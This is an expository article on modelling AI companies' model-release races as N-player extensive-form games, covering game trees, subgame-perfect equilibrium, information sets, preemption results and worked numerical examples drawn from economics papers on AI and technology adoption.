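# Sequential model-release competition among AI companies as an N-player extensive-form game

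## What is a release race, and what is a game tree?

A release race is a contest over timing among companies that each have a product good enough to sell. In artificial intelligence, the product is a model, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. A company can release its model now, or it can wait so that it can improve the model and test it longer for dangerous behaviour. But if it waits, a rival may release first and take customers who are hard to win back. So each company's best release date depends on the dates its rivals choose.

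Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions that depend on each other in this way. When the players (here, the companies) can react to one another as events unfold, the usual model is the extensive-form game, which can be drawn as a tree. Each fork in the tree is a decision, and each path from the root to a tip is one way events could go. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced such games in 1944. Kuhn developed the formulation behind the modern textbook versions in *Extensive games and the problem of information* (1953).

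### Release timing, development speed and safety spending

Talk of an "AI race" can refer to at least three different choices, and economists have modelled each of them.

Release timing is the choice of when customers get a model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study how competition affects when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes release timing as a monthly choice in which each of two developers either pays a fixed cost to release a model at the technical frontier or lets its current one age.

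Development speed is how fast a company's technology advances internally, whether or not anyone outside can use it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) separates development speed from release by including a deployment lag, so that a firm's internal capabilities earn profits, create risk and become visible to others only after some time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related choice, when to stop developing. Its two firms advance at a constant speed until they stop for good, and a firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built. In this model the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so a firm that kept developing but held its models back from customers would not reduce the danger.

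Safety spending is how much a company gives up to make its system less dangerous. The best-known model of it is from Armstrong and colleagues (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes that model in detail. Each of *n* competitors picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows that competitor down. The model has no dates, and each competitor chooses once and cannot react to the others, so it does not address who sees whose move.

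In practice the three choices affect each other. A month's delay allows another month of testing, and a faster laboratory has something to release sooner. But a company can change one without the others, since it can delay without testing anything, or double its testing staff and release on the same day. A release race in the strict sense takes the working model and the safety budget as given, so each company chooses only whether to release now or later. It also treats release as irreversible, which is a simplification because a company can switch off a service that it hosts, though it cannot recall copies of a model that customers have already downloaded.

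### A tree with two companies

Suppose two companies each have a working model. Company 1 decides first whether to release or wait. Company 2 sees this choice, then releases or waits. A company that waits releases a better and more thoroughly tested model some months later, with no further decision to make, so the tree has four possible endings. The profits below are invented, in units of $100 million.

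| Company 1 | Company 2 | Profit of company 1 | Profit of company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| releases | releases | 1 | 1 |
| releases | waits | 5 | 2 |
| waits | releases | 2 | 5 |
| waits | waits | 4 | 4 |

If both companies release now, they split the market with unfinished products and neither earns much. If only one releases now, it earns more than in any other outcome because of its first-mover advantage (the extra profit from releasing first). The other company releases a better product later and still earns something. If both wait, they share the market with good products, and their combined profit of 8 is the highest in the table.

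A decision node is a point where a company must decide, and the options there are called moves. This tree has three decision nodes: one for company 1 at the root, and one for company 2 after each of company 1's two possible moves. A history is the sequence of moves made so far. "Company 1 has waited" is a history, and so is the empty sequence before anyone has moved. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a game in terms of histories. The definition lists the players, the complete histories that could occur, whose turn it is after each incomplete history, and how each player ranks the complete histories.

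Payoffs are numbers that represent this ranking, and here they are profits. An ending may also depend on luck, such as whether a released model turns out to be faulty. Game theorists handle this by adding a fictitious player, called Chance or Nature, that moves with fixed probabilities and has no payoff. The 5 in the table could stand for a release that earns 6 with probability 5/6 and nothing with probability 1/6, if the company cares only about its average profit.

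A strategy is a full plan that specifies a move for every situation in which a company might have to decide. Company 1 has two strategies, release and wait. Company 2 has four, because it needs an answer to each of company 1's moves: it can always release, copy company 1, do the opposite of company 1, or always wait. The plan must also cover situations that never arise, because whether a threat is credible or empty depends on what the company would do in them. If company 1 releases, for example, company 2's strategy still includes the move it would have made had company 1 waited.

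### Equilibrium and empty threats

Pairing each strategy of company 1 with each strategy of company 2 gives eight combinations. Company 1's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Company 2 always releases | copies | does the opposite | always waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 releases** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | **5, 2** | **5, 2** |
| **Company 1 waits** | **2, 5** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither company could earn more by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its plan. In symbols, strategies s₁ and s₂ form a Nash equilibrium if u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(r₁, s₂) for every alternative r₁ that company 1 has, where u₁ is its payoff, and if the matching condition holds for company 2. The three cells in bold are Nash equilibria. The cells in which both companies wait and earn 4 each are not. If company 2 always waits, company 1 can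 earn 5 by releasing. If company 2 copies and company 1 waits, company 2 can earn more by releasing.

In the equilibrium at the bottom left, company 2 plans to release whatever happens. Company 1 believes this and waits, because its profit is 2 if it waits and 1 if it releases. Company 2 then releases and makes 5. Neither company can gain by changing its plan alone, so the combination is a Nash equilibrium. But if company 1 released anyway, company 2 would make 1 by releasing as well and 2 by finishing its model, so it would wait. Its plan to release regardless is therefore a threat that it would not want to carry out, and the plan can be part of a Nash equilibrium only because company 1 waits.

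Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out threats of this kind. A subgame is the part of the game that follows some history, provided that part could be a game by itself. Strategies are subgame-perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the companies never reach when they follow their strategies. Once company 1 has released, the only decision left is company 2's, and releasing is the worse choice for it, so the threat equilibrium is not subgame-perfect.

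In a finite tree where everyone sees every earlier move, there is a mechanical way to find what is left. Backward induction starts from the last decisions:

1. If company 1 has released, company 2 earns 1 by releasing and 2 by waiting, so it waits.
2. If company 1 has waited, company 2 earns 5 by releasing and 4 by waiting, so it releases.
3. Company 1 can therefore expect 5 from releasing and 2 from waiting, and it releases.

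In the tree's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, company 1 releases and company 2 does the opposite of whatever company 1 does. The remaining bold cell, where company 2 always waits, leads to the same events but fails the second step, because company 2 would release if company 1 waited. Backward induction always finds at least one equilibrium in a finite tree of this kind, a result that Osborne credits to Kuhn, but it may find several when there are ties. For example, if company 2 earned 1 instead of 2 by waiting after company 1's release, it would lose nothing by carrying out its threat, and the threat equilibrium would also be subgame-perfect.

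Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, in a German article on an oligopoly (a market with few sellers) whose demand is slow to adjust. *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) explains that the original purpose was to exclude equilibria that prescribe "disequilibrium behavior" in subgames that play never reaches. Selten had called the equilibria that pass this test "perfect". By 1975 he thought the word premature, because some difficulties with unreached parts of a game remained, so he renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter one. He also pointed out that detecting subgame perfection requires the game tree, because a table of strategies like the one above lists three equilibria and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

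Company 2 could still get its way if it could bind itself beforehand, say by signing customer contracts that made any delay ruinously expensive. Signing such a contract is a move that comes before company 1's decision and changes company 2's later payoffs, so it belongs in the tree. Osborne makes the same point about a monopolist who threatens a price war against any newcomer. Announcing the threat does not keep the newcomer out, because fighting does not pay once the newcomer has entered, but a binding commitment to fight would.

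It is less clear how well backward induction predicts what companies will do. On one reading, the companies work out each other's best moves, which requires company 1 to know company 2's payoffs and expect company 2 to act on them. Osborne prefers to think of a steady state, in which players have met the situation many times, with occasional mistakes, and have learned how others respond even to unusual moves. Neither reading fits AI companies perfectly, because they do not publish their expected profits and no two releases take place in quite the same market.

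### When company 2 cannot see the move

Now suppose that company 1 decides in secret, and company 2 must decide before it learns what company 1 chose. The tree keeps the same nodes, moves and payoffs, but company 2 can no longer tell which of its two decision nodes it has reached. Game theorists group such nodes into an information set, a set of nodes that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Company 2's two nodes, which were separate information sets in the original tree, now form a single one.

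Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, requires every node in an information set to have the same available moves, since otherwise the player could tell from its options which node it was at. Players must also remember what they knew and did earlier. A strategy then specifies one move per information set, so company 2 has only two strategies, release or wait, instead of four. It cannot plan to do the opposite of company 1. Bonanno illustrates this with a job candidate who receives an offer without learning whether another candidate has already turned it down, so she cannot plan to accept only if she was offered the job first.

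This is how a tree represents simultaneous choice. As Bonanno notes, either company can be drawn first, as long as the second does not know what the first has done. If company 1 sets its launch date on Monday and company 2 sets its own on Friday without knowing company 1's decision, their choices count as simultaneous even though they were made on different days.

| | Company 2 releases | Company 2 waits |
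|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 releases** | 1, 1 | **5, 2** |
| **Company 1 waits** | **2, 5** | 4, 4 |

There are again two bold cells, but this time subgame perfection rules out neither. A subgame cannot split an information set, so the only subgame here is the whole tree, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect. The outcome in which company 1 waits and company 2 earns 5 therefore survives, and it no longer depends on an empty threat. Company 2 releases because it expects company 1 to wait, and company 1 cannot prove otherwise before company 2 decides.

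In another equilibrium, each company releases with probability 1/2. If its rival does this, a company earns an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3 by releasing and ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3 by waiting, so neither company has a reason to change. The worst result for both, releasing together, happens one time in four.

Company 1 can count on earning 5 if company 2 sees its move before choosing. If the move is secret, company 1 may earn 5, 2 or an average of 3, depending on which equilibrium the companies play. Osborne gives the general version as an exercise. If company 2 has a single best response to each of company 1's moves, company 1 earns at least as much by moving first and being seen as it does in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game in which neither company randomises.

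## How can a release race among N companies be written as a finite game tree?

The two-company tree gave each company a single decision. A real company that waits this month can decide again next month, and it usually has several rivals. The general game therefore has N companies and T dates, such as the Mondays of one quarter. At each date, every company that has not yet released chooses to release or wait. Release is final, and a company that waits at all T dates never releases.

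Each path through the tree produces a list of release dates (r₁, r₂, …, r_N), where each entry is a date from 1 to T or "never". Company i's payoff, uᵢ(r₁, r₂, …, r_N), depends on the whole list, because its sales depend on how many rivals are in the market and for how long.

*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) models firms adopting a new technology, but its payoff rule fits this tree well. A firm earns nothing until it invests. After that it earns π(m) per unit of time, where m is the number of firms that have invested so far, and π(m) falls as m rises. The firm also pays a one-off cost that is lower the later it invests. In a release race, the falling cost can stand for everything a company gains by waiting, such as a better model or fewer faults to repair after launch.

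Suppose there are three companies and four dates. A company that has released earns π(1) = 10 per date while it is the only one and π(2) = 6 per date when two have released. Releasing costs 20 at date 1 and 8 at date 3. If company A releases at date 1, company B at date 3 and company C never, A earns 10 + 10 + 6 + 6 − 20 = 12, B earns 6 + 6 − 8 = 4, and C earns nothing. These totals must also include any profits after date 4, because the tree ends there.

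### What the companies see

The rules so far leave open what a company knows when it decides. There are three common assumptions:

- **Simultaneous moves.** At each date the remaining companies choose at the same time, and before the next date everyone sees who has released.
- **Fixed order.** At each date company 1 chooses first, company 2 sees its choice and then chooses, and so on down to company N.
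- **No observation.** No company learns anything about its rivals' moves until the game is over. This is equivalent to each company committing to a release date at the start. Reinganum analysed technology adoption by N firms this way in 1981.

The number of endings is the same in all three cases. Each company either releases on one of the T dates or never releases, so there are (T + 1)^N endings. With five companies and four dates, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 endings. The number of decision nodes is also the same if the tree shows simultaneous choices one after another. Each decision node splits one branch into two, so the tree has one fewer decision node than endings, or 3,124 in this example.

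What differs is how these nodes group into information sets. Under simultaneous moves, take a company that is still waiting at date t. Each rival has either released at one of the t − 1 earlier dates or not released yet, which makes t possibilities per rival and t^(N−1) for all of them together. Adding up the dates gives

1^(N−1) + 2^(N−1) + … + T^(N−1)

information sets per company. For five companies and four dates the sum is 1 + 16 + 81 + 256 = 354. With no observation, a waiting company knows only what the date is, so it has four information sets.

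Under a fixed order, a company also knows what the companies ahead of it have just done. Each of those companies has t + 1 possibilities instead of t, so the company in position i has (t + 1)^(i−1) × t^(N−i) information sets at date t. In the example, the total over all dates is 354 for the first company and 978 for the last.

| Five companies, four dates | Simultaneous moves | Fixed order | No observation |
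|---|---|---|---|
| Information sets per company | 354 | 354 to 978 | 4 |
| Information sets in total | 1,770 | 3,124 | 20 |
| Subgames, including the whole game | 1,024 | 3,124 | 1 |

The last row matters most for solving the game. Under a fixed order, a subgame begins at every node, so backward induction can solve the subgames one at a time. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) includes a proof that this procedure, repeated for every possible way of breaking ties, finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. With no observation, the whole tree is the only subgame, so subgame perfection again rules out no Nash equilibria.

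When companies move simultaneously, a subgame begins at each date after each possible record of past releases, and it opens with a joint choice by all the companies still waiting. Backward induction requires finding a Nash equilibrium of that joint choice before moving back a date. There may be several equilibria, as in the earlier example with secret moves, or every equilibrium may involve randomising. The equilibrium that companies are expected to play at a late date affects the value of waiting at all earlier dates, so a single tree can have many solutions.

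For AI companies, simultaneous moves with visible past releases seem the best starting point, because a launch becomes public within hours but a plan to launch next week usually stays private. A game with a fixed order of moves is easier to solve, but AI companies don't take turns, and the last company to move would get an advantage that comes only from how the tree is drawn.

### Treating rivals as interchangeable

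A company with 354 information sets and two moves at each has 2³⁵⁴ strategies, a 107-digit number. That is too many to list, but most of the differences between the strategies don't matter if the rivals are alike.

If a company cares only about how many rivals released at each past date, and not which ones, its 354 information sets reduce to 56. If it cares only about the total number of rivals that have released so far, they reduce to 16: one at the first date, when nobody has released, and five at each of the three later dates, for zero to four rivals. When all the companies are identical, the 1,024 subgames also reduce to 16 distinct ones, few enough to solve by hand.

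Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler make the strongest of these simplifications. In their model, a firm's strategy depends on how many others have invested, not on when they did so. This loses nothing under their payoff rule, because future profits depend only on the number of firms in the market. Timing would matter in an AI race where customers get used to a product over time, because a rival with a six-month head start would be harder to displace than one that launched last week. That case needs the 56. If one rival has a billion users and another is a start-up, they are not interchangeable, though sorting rivals into two or three types would still save a lot of work.

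### Adding chance

The tree uses chance moves at different points to represent whether a model turns out to be unsafe and whether a training run fails.

The tree should start with a chance move that determines whether each model is safe, because a model is safe or unsafe before anyone finds out. Choi and colleagues build their two-firm, two-period model this way, with four possible combinations of safe and unsafe technologies. The two results can be correlated, since AI companies use similar methods. Neither firm sees the draw. A firm that waits in the first period runs a test, and only that firm learns the result. A firm that deploys reveals to everyone whether its technology is safe. It can withdraw an unsafe technology, so deployment is not final in this model, although it is in the general tree.

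With five companies there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of safe and unsafe models, which raises the number of endings from 3,125 to 100,000. If no company learns which models are safe until the game ends, each company still has 354 information sets. If all companies learn whether a model is safe when it is released, a rival at date t has 2t − 1 possible records instead of t, and each company has 1 + 81 + 625 + 2,401 = 3,108 information sets, even without private tests.

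The tree represents a training run that can fail as a chance move at the start of each date. This move determines whether a company without a working model gets one, and a company without one can only wait. Rivals normally cannot see the result, so when a company has not released, they cannot tell whether it is holding a model back or has nothing to release. Their information sets must therefore contain both possibilities.

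### A precedent from the cinema

Film studios face a release game with many players and a finite list of dates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Game-theoretical Approach to Analyze Film Release Time*, give each of n studios one film and let it choose one of m time slots. Slot j has an audience of d_j, and film i has a popularity θᵢ. The films in a slot divide its audience in proportion to their popularity, so film i receives

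d_j × θᵢ / (total popularity of the films in slot j).

In the extensive-form version, studios choose one after another and see all earlier choices. The paper's running example has three films with popularity 4, 3 and 2, and two slots with audiences of 12 and 9. Call the films A, B and C, and suppose their studios choose in that order.

1. If A takes the larger slot, B takes the smaller one, because C will then prefer to join A (for an audience of 4) over joining B (for 3.6). A gets 8, B gets 9 and C gets 4.
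2. If A takes the smaller slot, B takes the larger one and C follows it there. A gets 9, B gets 7.2 and C gets 4.8.
3. A therefore chooses the smaller slot.

A studio that looked only at the choices made so far would have put A in the larger slot and lost an audience of 1.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the studios choose simultaneously, there is always a Nash equilibrium in which no studio randomises. When studios choose in turn and all films are equally popular, those that choose earlier do better. Choosing early can outweigh having the stronger film. Suppose two release slots have audiences of 1.2 and 1, and one film is four times as popular as the other. If the studio with the weaker film takes the larger slot first, the other studio would get only 0.96 by joining it. It therefore takes the smaller slot and gets 1, while the first studio gets 1.2.

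The paper also compares the model with Chinese box-office records. Weighted by revenue, 84% to 91% of films would have gained less than 10% by moving a given number of slots, up to four in either direction. This is moderate support at best. The test checks each shift separately, so the share of films that would have gained less than 10% from every shift could be lower. It also concerns the equilibrium of simultaneous choice, not the order of moves. Some separate evidence about the order comes from 130 films, among which those that took at least 100 million at the box office had set their dates 98 days ahead on average, compared with 26 days for those that took less than 1 million.

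The results do not carry over to AI, because the incentives are different. A studio picks its date once, in advance, and the studio that chooses first may be the last to open. A film in this model earns money only in its own slot, so opening before a rival brings no lasting advantage, and waiting does not make the film better. The studios are trying to avoid each other, while AI companies in a release race are trying to get ahead of each other and can wait to see what their rivals do before deciding.

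The computational difficulties of the film-release game also apply to AI companies. The number of endings grows exponentially with the number of studios, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether there is a fast way to find the subgame-perfect equilibrium when the films differ. If each studio can release several films, as AI companies release several products, there may be no equilibrium without randomising.

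### The nearest models of AI

As of December 2026, no published AI paper appears to solve a release game with a finite number of dates and any number of companies. Each existing model has some of these features.

Choi and colleagues' model has a finite number of dates, but only two firms and two periods. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also has a fixed number of rounds, but only one laboratory, so no rival might release first. Both attackers and defenders want to use the laboratory's model. The laboratory can release it to everyone, give defenders access some rounds early, or withhold it from attackers to the end. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, two developers choose simultaneously each month, but they release repeatedly and there is no last month.

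Other release models let companies act at any moment. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), two firms have models that improve the longer the firms wait to release them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work. The game ends when one of them deploys it.

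Existing models with more than two companies describe development rather than release. In each round of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), every company chooses either safe development, which moves it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it forward 1.5 steps. Fudenberg and Koh extend one of their results on stopping development from two firms to n. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a one-shot game between two countries and lists a dynamic version and an n-player version as future work.

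### Finite dates or continuous time

Continuous time allows the use of calculus and looks more realistic than a list of dates, since companies can release at any moment. But it can leave a company without a best release time, which cannot happen in a finite tree. Suppose a company wants to release as late as possible before a rival that will launch at midnight on 1 June. If the calendar has one date per day, it releases on 31 May. In continuous time, there is always a later moment before midnight, so it has no best choice.

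This problem affects the central result about preemption. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, show that when two firms can each move first, the threat of preemption removes the advantage of moving first, because the first adoption comes so early that leader and follower earn the same. A firm will adopt that early only if its rival would otherwise adopt almost immediately. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, explains that ordinary random timing cannot produce this threat because the rival would have to adopt at an infinite rate just after that date. Fudenberg and Tirole therefore had to invent a new kind of randomised strategy.

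Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, instead treated continuous time as a calendar with infinitely fine divisions. In their framework, a strategy is a set of instructions that a player could follow on any calendar, and the outcome in continuous time is the limit as the gaps between dates shrink. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler use this framework for N firms. They add a rule that if several firms try to invest at the same instant, a lottery picks one, and the others can then decide whether to follow immediately.

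A tree with many dates is a good substitute for continuous time for the main preemption result. Steg proves that on any calendar the two-firm game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy, and that this equilibrium approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's result as the dates get closer together. But the game also has equilibria in which the firms take turns being ready to adopt, and their outcome can depend on where the dates fall and which firm goes first.

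The difference matters more for companies that would like to wait together. For some payoffs, Fudenberg and Tirole find equilibria in which both firms adopt together at a late date. On a calendar these equilibria disappear, because a firm earns slightly more by adopting one date before the agreed one. This gain shrinks as the dates get closer together and vanishes in continuous time. Joint waiting can therefore survive on a fine calendar only if companies ignore very small gains.

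### Why the last date matters

At date T, a company that has not released must do so or give up for good, and no rival can react afterwards. Backward induction starts there, so an assumption about the last date affects the solution at every earlier date. Steg compares this with the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. If the players repeat the game a known number of times, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, because betrayal can no longer be punished. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

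AI companies do not have a known last date. Setting a last date T could be justified if the tree covers a single generation of models and T is roughly when the next generation will make this one obsolete. Even then, the companies would have only a rough idea of T, and their behavior in this generation could affect the next. A simple check is to add one more date and solve the game again. If the date of the first release changes a lot, the result depends more on the choice of T than on the competition.

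Some models have no fixed ending. The race in *Humans Are More Diverse* lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and no company knows which round will be the last. Steg's calendars go on forever, but from some point on adopting is certain to be the best choice, so backward induction can start there.

One can also work backwards through the companies instead of the dates. In Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's game, the last firm left has no one to preempt, so it invests on the date it would choose if it were alone. From that date, one can work out what the second-to-last firm will do, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Koh apply similar reasoning to stopping development rather than to release. Once the technology is risky enough, a firm left developing alone would prefer to stop. If two are left,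 either can stop and expect the other to follow, and the same argument extends to any number of firms, provided each sees immediately when another stops.

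## How early do two companies release when each can see the other's moves?

Two identical companies must each release a model at date 1, 2 or 3. A model is worth 40 if released at date 1, 80 at date 2 and 100 at date 3, because it keeps improving until release. The company that releases first gets 70% of its own model's value, and the other gets 30% of its own. If they release on the same date, each gets half of its own model's value. At each date, the companies choose simultaneously, having seen all earlier releases.

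Backward induction starts at date 3. If neither company has released by then, both do so and earn 50 each. If one has already released, the other earns 30, which is more than the 24 it could have made by following at date 2. When nobody has released at date 1, the payoffs at date 2 are therefore:

| | Company 2 releases | Company 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 releases** | **40, 40** | 56, 30 |
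| **Company 1 waits** | 30, 56 | 50, 50 |

Company 1 earns more by releasing than by waiting, whatever company 2 does. It earns 56 instead of 50 if company 2 waits, and 40 instead of 30 if company 2 releases. The same is true for company 2, so both release and each earns 40.

If both companies wait at date 1, each can expect to earn 40, whereas a company that releases alone would earn 28. If its rival releases at date 1, a company earns 20 by also releasing then and 30 by waiting until date 3. Waiting is better in both cases, so neither company releases at date 1. Both release at date 2, although each would earn 50 if both waited until date 3.

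The result depends on the share *s* that goes to the company that releases first. Releasing alone at date 2 earns 80*s*, which is more than 50 only when *s* is above 62.5%. When *s* is below 60%, both companies wait until date 3. Between 60% and 62.5% there are two equilibria without randomising, because each company wants to release at date 2 only if it expects the other to. When *s* is above 80%, a second equilibrium appears in which both release at date 1 and earn just 20 each. Neither gains by waiting alone, because the follower would earn even less.

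### More dates, earlier releases

With only three dates, a company cannot release slightly before its rival. Suppose the calendar has four more dates between dates 1 and 2, and the model's value rises by 8 at each step. A company that follows still does best by waiting for the last date, when it earns 30. The table works backwards from the date when the model is worth 80. Its "both wait" column assumes that the companies use the same strategy at later dates.

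| Value of the model | Release alone | Both release | Follow | Both wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 | 40 | 30 | 50 | both release |
| 72 | 50.4 | 36 | 30 | 40 | both release |
| 64 | 44.8 | 32 | 30 | 36 | both release |
| 56 | 39.2 | 28 | 30 | 32 | one releases, or both randomise |
| 48 | 33.6 | 24 | 30 | 30.4 | one releases, or both randomise |
| 40 | 28 | 20 | 30 | 30.3 | both wait |

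When the model is worth 64 or more, both companies release, because even a tie is better for them than following. When it is worth 48 or 56, a company would like to release alone but would rather follow than tie, so one company can lead while the other holds back. If the companies use identical strategies, each releases with a probability of about 35% at 48 and 78% at 56.

The first release can now come when the model is worth 48 instead of 80. With still more dates, it moves earlier, towards the point where the model is worth about 42.9, because 70% of that is 30, the same as the payoff from following. Each company then earns about 30, down from 40 on the three-date calendar, so being able to react faster makes both worse off.

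### The preemption argument

Fudenberg and Tirole describe this process with payoff curves. L(t) is the leader's payoff if the first adoption happens at time t, and F(t) is the follower's payoff from its best response. M(t) is each firm's payoff if both adopt at t. Early on, the technology is too expensive to be worth adopting, so F is above L. Later L rises above F, and the date when they cross is the preemption date.

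Steg (2016) plots the curves for an easily solved example in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm earns 0.03 a year while it is the only adopter and 0.012 a year once both have adopted. The discount rate is 2% a year, and the cost of adopting after t years, discounted to the start, is e^(−0.1t).

A follower chooses its date t to maximise 0.6e^(−0.02t) − e^(−0.1t), where the first term is the discounted value of earning 0.012 a year from that date on. The best date is year 26.5, which gives a payoff of 0.28. A firm that was certain to be first would adopt in year 15, earn the higher income until year 26.5, and get a payoff of 0.36.

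But neither firm can be certain of being first. If one plans to adopt in year 15, the other can earn almost 0.36 by adopting just before it, compared with 0.28 by following. The firm that planned on year 15 would then want to adopt slightly earlier than its rival. This undercutting stops at year 7.2, when leading is also worth only 0.28 and being first no longer has any advantage. At any earlier date, a firm would rather follow.

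A tie in year 7.2 would be a disaster for both firms. They would each pay the high early cost and share the market from the start, leaving each with a payoff of only 0.03. Steg shows how firms on a calendar with closely spaced dates can threaten to adopt almost immediately and still avoid ties. In the equilibrium where both firms use the same strategy, each firm's probability of adopting at a date after the crossing approaches

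(L − F) / (L − M).

Just after the crossing, L − F is close to zero, so each firm is unlikely to adopt at any particular date. The chance that both adopt on the same date is much smaller. But there are so many dates that one of the firms adopts almost at once. In the limit, exactly one firm adopts at the crossing, and it is equally likely to be either.

This result holds only if payoffs change smoothly and the race begins before the curves cross. If the race begins later, L is already well above F, so each firm adopts with a substantial probability and both may adopt at the same time by accident. Uncertainty can have a similar effect. *Symmetric equilibrium strategies in game theoretic real option models* (2012) shows that in many models with random payoffs it is wrong to assume such accidents have zero probability.

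### The same argument for AI models

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* applies the argument to two AI companies. In its numerical example, a model's quality after t units of development time is 1 − e^(−t), so it improves ever more slowly towards a maximum of 1. A model's value is its quality on release, discounted at a rate of 0.1. The first company to release gets 70% of its model's value, and the second gets 30% of its own model's value.

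A company with no rival would maximise e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)). The maximum is 0.715, at t = ln 11, or about 2.40. A follower has nobody left to preempt, so it also releases at 2.40 and gets 30% of 0.715, or 0.21. The preemption date is the time at which leading pays the same:

0.7e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)) = 0.21.

The solution is t = 0.38. If t is measured in years, the leader releases after less than five months, with a model of quality 0.32. The follower releases about two years later, with a model of quality 0.91.

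The same calculation can be repeated for other first-mover shares:

| Leader's share | First release | Payoff of each company |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.67 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A larger reward for being first leaves both companies with less, even the one that wins it. Even a 51% share brings the first release forward by 0.73. Such a small advantage had no effect in the three-date tree because the companies could not undercut each other between dates.

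The preprint gives the same preemption date but states that both companies release then, which cannot be an equilibrium. In a tie at 0.38, each company would get half of about 0.31, or 0.15, while a company that let its rival go first would get 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. The problem does not depend on these numbers, because at the preemption date a 70% share of the model's value is worth exactly as much as following, so a 50% share must be worth less.

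The preprint also proves that the companies cannot both choose the same release date before 2.40, because either would gain by releasing a moment earlier. In the preprint's model, if one company develops faster, it releases first, and the slower one follows at the date it would have chosen alone. The proof for identical companies adapts an argument by Fudenberg and Tirole. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) explains that, in this argument, one firm adopts early and the other waits.

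In equilibrium, therefore, one company releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. This undermines the preprint's prediction, based on the supposed tie, that major AI releases should cluster in narrow windows.

Ties can still happen by accident if companies can act only on certain dates. Suppose the dates are 0.1 apart, or about five weeks if the unit is a year, and both companies use the same randomised strategy. They then release on the same date about 43% of the time. With dates 0.01 apart, or about four days, they tie 12% of the time. The prediction of one leader and one follower is therefore reliable only when companies can react to each other's launches very quickly.

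The monthly game in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* has no ties either, at least in equilibria without randomising. When a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of the developers' combined annual revenue, each developer follows the other's release after a month or two, so the lead changes 8 to 12 times a year. At costs of 4% to 6%, each waits five or six months. Between 1% and 3%, the game has no equilibrium without randomising.

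### When a head start must last to be worth something

The fixed 70% share is a strong assumption. A company gets it whether it releases one day or two years before its rival, and keeps it even when the rival's model is nearly three times as good. Both features make it attractive to release early with a poor model.

Smirnov and Wait consider a case where the leader's advantage grows as customers gain experience with its product. If the follower enters g units of time after the leader, the leader's market share is 1 − ½e^(−g/2). A head start of one unit gives the leader about 70% of the market, while one of 0.01 gives it barely more than half.

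If this formula replaces the fixed share in the AI example, a follower keeps losing customers until it releases, so its best response to an early release is to follow at 0.98 instead of 2.40. After 0.98, it would respond to a release almost at once, leaving the leader with hardly any advantage. When the possible release dates are closely spaced, solving the game by backward induction shows that both companies release together at about 0.98. Each earns 0.28, which is more than the 0.21 it gets under the fixed share and more than it could earn by releasing alone earlier.

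So releases might still cluster, but for a different reason from the one in the preprint. That depends on whether a lead of a few days wins customers for good or only until the rival launches.

Quality can weaken the rush too. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, study two firms whose product improves at a constant rate until launch. The leader earns monopoly profits until the follower arrives. After that, each firm's profit depends on how much better or worse its product is. There are two possible outcomes:

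- **Preemption:** the curves L and F cross before L reaches its peak, so the firms undercut each other until leading and following pay the same.
- **Maturation:** L peaks before the curves cross. One firm launches a basic product at the peak, and the other keeps developing and launches a better one later. The follower earns more, so it has no reason to get in first.

In the worked example, maturation requires the most demanding customers to value quality about 30 times as much as the least demanding, a threshold found by solving the example's formulas. That is a large difference, so preemption is the usual outcome in this example even though the later product is better. AI customers vary a lot, from people asking for a recipe to companies running coding agents, but it is hard to say whether they vary that much.

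### How strong is the first-mover advantage in AI?

Choi and colleagues give three reasons why releasing first might be an advantage. Users' prompts and corrections can be used as training data, so a popular model improves and attracts more users. A company with a better model can use it to speed up research on the next one. And customers who have taught an assistant their preferences, or built it into their work, lose that effort if they switch.

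AI-aided research seems the weakest of these reasons to release early. A company can use a model internally without selling it, so the research advantage goes to whoever develops the model first, even if that company releases it later. User data and switching costs, by contrast, depend on having customers.

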